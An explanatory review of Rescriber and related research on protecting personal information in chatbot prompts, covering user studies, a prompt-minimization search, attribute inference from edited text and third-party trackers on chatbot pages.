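Abstraction worked well when the general phrase kept the information the task needed. One participant was happy to replace "Yonkers, NY" with "a city in NY" because ChatGPT could still recommend places in the region. Another rejected the tool's suggestion to replace "downtown Troy" with "State Park", which is a different kind of place. "My city" also worked poorly because it gave ChatGPT no information about the local climate or services.

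One failure made the text more revealing. The tool changed a phrase about having a baby to "unplanned pregnancy", which the participant felt was worse than the original. The replacement was meant to be more private, but the model had inferred a detail that wasn't in the phrase.

People used abstraction less than the team expected, partly because they couldn't predict what it would produce. One person forgot it was there, and another confused it with replacement. A third was puzzled that write-back didn't restore the original therapy type.

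People also disagreed about what to hide in the same text. In the therapist letter, one participant was comfortable obscuring health details, while another worried that the result would be too generic. This supports the decision to let users choose, although they were guessing what ChatGPT needed. One woman expected a less thorough answer when she removed health information from her own prompt, but she found the new reply very similar to the old one.

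### What people learned

Seven of the twelve participants said the highlights alerted them to information they hadn't thought of as sensitive. One was surprised to see the name of a bookshop flagged, then decided it made sense. Another learned to mask "polyvagal therapist" after one version flagged it, and kept masking it when the other version didn't flag it.

All of this happened within a single interview, so it is weak evidence of lasting learning. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) checked the same ten students again at least a week after the last session and reported the results in a companion paper, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*. Only three students had mentioned masking individual items as a way to protect themselves before the study, but all ten did afterwards.

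The students had learned a technique, but their ideas of what counts as sensitive hardly changed. Only two opened the panel's privacy explanations, and only one read any of them. The study had no comparison group, and students who could describe masking in a survey may not do it without the panel.

### The cost of being interrupted

Some of Rescriber's users disliked having to stop and review their messages. One said it was "a shame" to have to change how they used ChatGPT, because their instinct was just to type. Another, who already avoided sensitive details, thought the extra steps might not be worth the effort.

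Others wanted the tool to interrupt them more. One participant asked for a safeguard against pressing Enter by accident. The students' panel worked more like this. It appeared when they pressed send and let them choose whether to continue. Seven of the ten students found the timing helpful, but Hadi Nezhad and colleagues report that two found the repeated pop-ups tedious, especially when the panel flagged names they didn't mind sharing.

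This kind of irritation tends to grow with repetition, but both teams watched people use their tools for only about an hour. They couldn't see whether someone who pastes text into ChatGPT ten times a day would keep checking the highlights or start to ignore them. A researcher was also always present, which may have made participants more careful and more polite about the tool.

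## How strong is the case for user-controlled protection on the device?

Zhou and colleagues built Rescriber on an argument about who should control privacy protection and where it should happen. In outline:

1. People differ in what they find sensitive and in how much privacy they'll give up for a better answer, so no automatic filter can decide for all of them.
2. Users lose direct control of information once it leaves their device, so protection has to come before sending, and they have to be able to see it.
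3. The checker has to run locally, because a remote one would receive the same unedited draft that the user is trying to protect.
4. Small models are already good enough to start with.

The Rescriber paper presents the tool as a complement to the protections that developers build into models. Developers can strip personal information from training data, limit how much a model memorises from any one example, or try to make a trained model "unlearn" it. All of these methods have gaps, but a detail that the user never sends doesn't need their protection.

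In a November 2025 interview published by Northeastern University as *The five crucial ways LLMs can endanger your privacy*, Li discusses a review of more than 1,300 computer science papers on privacy and language models. Li found that 92% of the papers focused on memorization and leakage, and that four other threats got too little attention: consent forms that obscure what a company collects, AI agents that ignore privacy norms, inference of personal facts from harmless-looking data, and the gathering of scattered details about one person.

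Rescriber mostly addresses the well-studied threats. It does help with consent because, according to Li, every company the researchers examined could keep some chats even after a user opted out. It does much less to prevent inference or the gathering of scattered details.

### People differ, but not about everything

The interviews support the claim that people differ in what they consider sensitive. One participant didn't mind asking a question about Indian people but thought that adding "people like me" gave too much away. Another had asked ChatGPT about an employee who'd had a baby, but called the employee a friend. A filter for names and numbers would have missed both details.

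The 2026 minimization study by Zhou and colleagues has better evidence because it measured disagreement. At least five people judged which version was more private in each of 150 pairs of edited prompts, or whether the two were equal. Only 73 of the pairs got the same answer from at least 80% of their judges.

That still leaves many clear cases. The team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make the same comparisons. It matched people's judgments on 89% of the pairs where agreement was high, and on 71% of pairs overall. Software could plausibly handle the clear cases and leave the rest to the user. At least one of Rescriber's participants, who said the tool "doesn't necessarily force me" to remove anything, might have welcomed that. Differences between people are a good reason to let users overrule a filter, but a weaker reason to make them approve every change.

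### Visible protection can mislead

A company can protect data in ways users can't see, for example by processing prompts in secured hardware that limits what it keeps. Zhou and colleagues object that people have little reason to trust measures they can't see working. Their point about trust is fair, but protection that users can't see may still be strong.

People can trust visible protection too much. Rescriber's users rated its two versions about equally, although they removed only half as much personal information with the Llama3-8B version as with the other. Zhou and colleagues worry that this creates a "false sense of privacy", in which users assume the tool will remove everything. Someone who believes that might paste in more personal information than they would without the tool, though nobody has measured this.

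The Rescriber paper proposes two kinds of remedy. The first is to make the detector miss less, by training the small model for the task or combining the findings of several models. The second is to correct users' expectations by showing them results from more than one model. The second idea came from the interviews, where participants realised that one version had missed something when they saw the other flag it.

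The team tested neither remedy. Showing results from several models would probably work better than a written warning, since most of the students in Hadi Nezhad and colleagues' experiment didn't act on the warning they saw. But a second model can only reveal what it detects. If neither model looks for health information, the user will see two matching lists and may feel safer than before.

### Trusting the extension instead

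One participant described the tool as "offsetting the privacy concern away from ChatGPT onto this extension". The worry is reasonable, because the tool has to read every prompt it checks. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the security firm Koi on supposed privacy extensions that sold the AI conversations of 8 million users.

Users can partly check that the extension keeps their text on the device. It processes text locally and doesn't need a server, and the team has published the source code, so outsiders can look for anything that sends text elsewhere. Users of the 2026 release can also disconnect from the internet and see that detection still works.

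However, that test can't show what the extension does once the connection is back. Most people also can't read the code or check that the copy in the Chrome Web Store matches it. They still have to trust the developer, but with a remote checker they would also have to trust its operator with every draft.

Running the model locally is also getting easier. According to *As We May Search* (2026), Chrome now ships with a small Google model, Gemini Nano, and Apple runs its own models on its devices. A privacy tool could use one of these models instead of requiring people to install one, but it would still have to find personal information reliably.

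Llama3-8B missed too much personal information to work unsupervised, but a small model like it could still be good enough to start with as a reminder to users.

### Who knows what the chatbot needs?

To minimise a prompt, someone has to judge how sensitive each detail is and whether the chatbot needs it. Users are well placed to judge sensitivity, but they can only guess what the chatbot needs. Zhou and colleagues make this criticism of user-led tools, including Rescriber, in the minimization study, which two of Rescriber's authors wrote with Niloofar Mireshghallah. They write that such tools depend on what "feels safe" to the user and can't guarantee that the chatbot's answer will stay as good.

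They define the minimum disclosure for a particular prompt and a particular chatbot. Suppose prompt *x* contains several personal items, and *a* is a list of actions, one for each item: retain it, abstract it or redact it. The best list is the one that solves this problem:

maximise Priv(τ(*x*; *a*)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(*x*; *a*)); *a*)) ≥ γ

Here τ(*x*; *a*) is the edited prompt, F is the chatbot that answers it, and R is write-back. Priv measures how private the edited prompt is, Util measures how good the restored answer is, and γ is the lowest acceptable quality. The user should hide as much as possible while keeping the answer's quality at or above γ.

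The team set γ so that any loss of quality counted as failure. To check this choice, they asked 90 people to compare answers to full and edited prompts. Under this setting, people preferred the full prompt's answer 32.6% of the time and the edited prompt's answer 30.5% of the time, and rated the rest equal. When the team let the quality score fall by one point out of ten, people preferred the full prompt's answer 42.5% of the time and the edited prompt's answer 26.6% of the time.

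The program has to search for the minimum because each item can be redacted, abstracted or retained, which gives a prompt with ten items 3^10, or 59,049, possible combinations. It first tests each item alone. If redacting and abstracting an item both make the answer worse, the program retains that item in every later version. It then starts from the most private combination still available. If the answer isn't good enough, the program makes new versions by relaxing one item by one step, from redact to abstract or from abstract to retain. It always tries the most private untested version next, as ranked by the trained Qwen model, and stops at the first one that gets a good enough answer.

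Zhou and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides with a request to plan a trip from Houston to San Francisco and Yosemite on particular dates in January. In the final version, Yosemite stays, vaguer phrases replace San Francisco and Houston, and placeholders replace California and both dates.

The experiments used 315 everyday prompts from two collections of real conversations, ShareGPT and WildChat, and 218 multiple-choice questions from MedQA (medicine) and CaseHOLD (law). Nine models answered them, ranging from GPT-5 to a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The table shows how much of the personal information the search could redact:

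| Model answering the prompt | Everyday prompts | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 32.1% |

These figures describe the chatbot that answers the prompt, not the model that checks it. Someone who uses a small local checker with GPT-5 can still leave out most of the personal details, as long as a person or a tool correctly picks which ones to remove.

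A further experiment tested whether models could minimize disclosure without a search. Each model received a prompt with the personal items already marked and chose what to do with each one. Most of the resulting prompts disclosed more than the minimum that the search had found for GPT-5. The models tended to choose a vaguer phrase where a placeholder would have been enough. Even GPT-5 redacted only 13.8% of the items in the ShareGPT prompts.

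The smaller models' choices showed little sign of judgment. Qwen2.5-7B, which is close in size to Llama3-8B, chose abstraction for 98.7% of the ShareGPT items and redaction for the rest. The smallest Qwen model couldn't do the task. It returned actions that weren't on the list or copied back the draft it was given.

A small model without special training may be able to point out personal information, but people shouldn't rely on it to determine which details the chatbot needs. Rescriber mostly avoids this problem by leaving the choice to the user, but the user doesn't know which details are needed either. With a strong chatbot, it might work better to replace all the personal information with placeholders first, then restore details if the answer falls short. This would sometimes require a second attempt, because Zhou and colleagues found that masking every item often spoils the answer.

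Starting with placeholders also protects more. When the team had other language models try to guess the hidden items in the ShareGPT prompts, the models recovered 14.9% of the items abstracted into vaguer phrases but only 5.1% of those redacted with placeholders. This makes the apparent loss of abstraction in the 2026 release less serious, especially as few items needed a vaguer phrase with GPT-5.

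The search can't serve as the privacy tool because, for everyday prompts, it compares each new answer with the chatbot's answer to the full prompt. The company would therefore receive all the personal information before the search began. Zhou and colleagues hope to use the results to train a small local model that makes the choices in one step. They also suggest that chatbot companies supply such a model with each release, because the minimum information a prompt needs differs between chatbots. Users would then be relying on the company that receives their information to advise them on how much to share.

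### What the rest of the text gives away

Even well-chosen placeholders leave the rest of the message intact, so a chatbot could still work out a removed city from a mention of a local landmark. Rescriber's threat model excludes this kind of attribute inference, but someone who removes their city from a prompt presumably doesn't want the chatbot to infer it.

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well people and software could prevent a language model from inferring personal facts from text. They used 32 short synthetic comments, each of which allowed a model to infer one fact about the writer, such as age, occupation or place of birth. They asked 240 American adults to guess what a model could infer from four of the comments and to rewrite each one to prevent this. People recognised the inferable fact 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random guessing.

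The researchers also had ChatGPT and Rescriber edit the comments, then checked whether a model could still infer the fact:

| Who or what edited the text | Edits that blocked the inference |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.0% |
| Participants | 27.6% |
| Rescriber, replacement | 24.0% |
| Rescriber, abstraction | 12.0% |

Rescriber's results cover only the 78% of comments in which it found personal information. That would be 25 of the 32, so its percentages correspond to six successes with replacement and three with abstraction. If the untouched comments count as failures, the rates fall to about 19% and 9%. With so few comments, the small gap between the participants and Rescriber's replacement method means little.

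Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Rescriber was designed to remove stated personal information, not to prevent inference. The comparison was also uneven, because the participants and ChatGPT were told which fact to hide and Rescriber wasn't. ChatGPT scored better, but it is little help to someone who wants to keep the text from OpenAI, since they would have to send it there for rewriting.

One comment mentioned holiday photos taken by "my wife". When Rescriber's replacement method changed those words to [NAME1], the model could no longer infer that the writer was married. When the abstraction method changed them to "a family member", the model still inferred it correctly, on the grounds that people with families are often married.

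Hiding details worked very well in the minimization study, but its WildChat prompts stated the facts outright, whereas Wang and colleagues chose comments that only hinted at them. The attacking models' first guess at a name in the WildChat prompts was right 90.3% of the time before editing and never afterwards. For occupations, the figure fell from 85.4% to 8.0%. Removing a stated detail usually protects that detail, but it doesn't remove other clues.

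Wang and colleagues conclude that privacy protection "cannot depend on user vigilance", which is a serious objection to any tool that relies on users to notice what it missed. But they suggest that software could either rewrite the text automatically or point out revealing clues, suggest changes and let the user decide. The second option is Rescriber's approach with a different detector. The main obstacle is building a detector that can find such clues on a laptop.

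Personal information is harder to protect in longer tasks. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) points out that Rescriber protects a single exchange with a chatbot, while an AI agent may pass the text on to its memory, searches and other tools.

### Scripts on the chatbot's own page

Removing personal information from a prompt before sending it helps only if nobody has already read the draft. Rescriber checks the draft in ChatGPT's text box, which is part of a web page that may also run code from advertising and analytics companies.

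Bekos and colleagues looked for this kind of tracking on 42 chatbot sites in May 2026. They used a modified browser that records which script reads which part of a page and where it sends the result. On 21 sites, outside trackers received the titles of conversations, which chatbots usually generate from the user's prompt. On nine, the trackers received the exact words of a prompt.

Microsoft Clarity, a service that records how visitors use a page, read the prompt directly from the input field on two of those nine sites, ZenoChat and Writesonic. The researchers saw this when they submitted a prompt. They didn't test whether Clarity would also capture text that a user typed and then removed before sending, which is the case that matters for Rescriber.

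The findings on ChatGPT are more reassuring. Bekos and colleagues found that trackers received conversation titles but not prompts, and OpenAI has since removed those trackers. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) tested 20 chatbots in *Tracking Conversations* and also saw no ChatGPT prompt text going to outside companies. Both teams looked mainly at outside companies, so their results don't show what OpenAI's own code reads from the text box before the user presses send.

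Write-back may also expose personal details, because Clarity can read the visible text of a conversation as well as the input field. If Rescriber restores the details by changing the page's text, as browser extensions commonly do, a tracker like Clarity could read them. Neither team tested Rescriber, so this leak is only a possibility.

Bekos and colleagues say that blocking the tracking scripts, which ordinary browser privacy tools can do, would have prevented the leaks they saw. Rescriber's developers could also move the editing into a separate extension window, so that the text is copied into ChatGPT's box only after the user has finished cleaning it.
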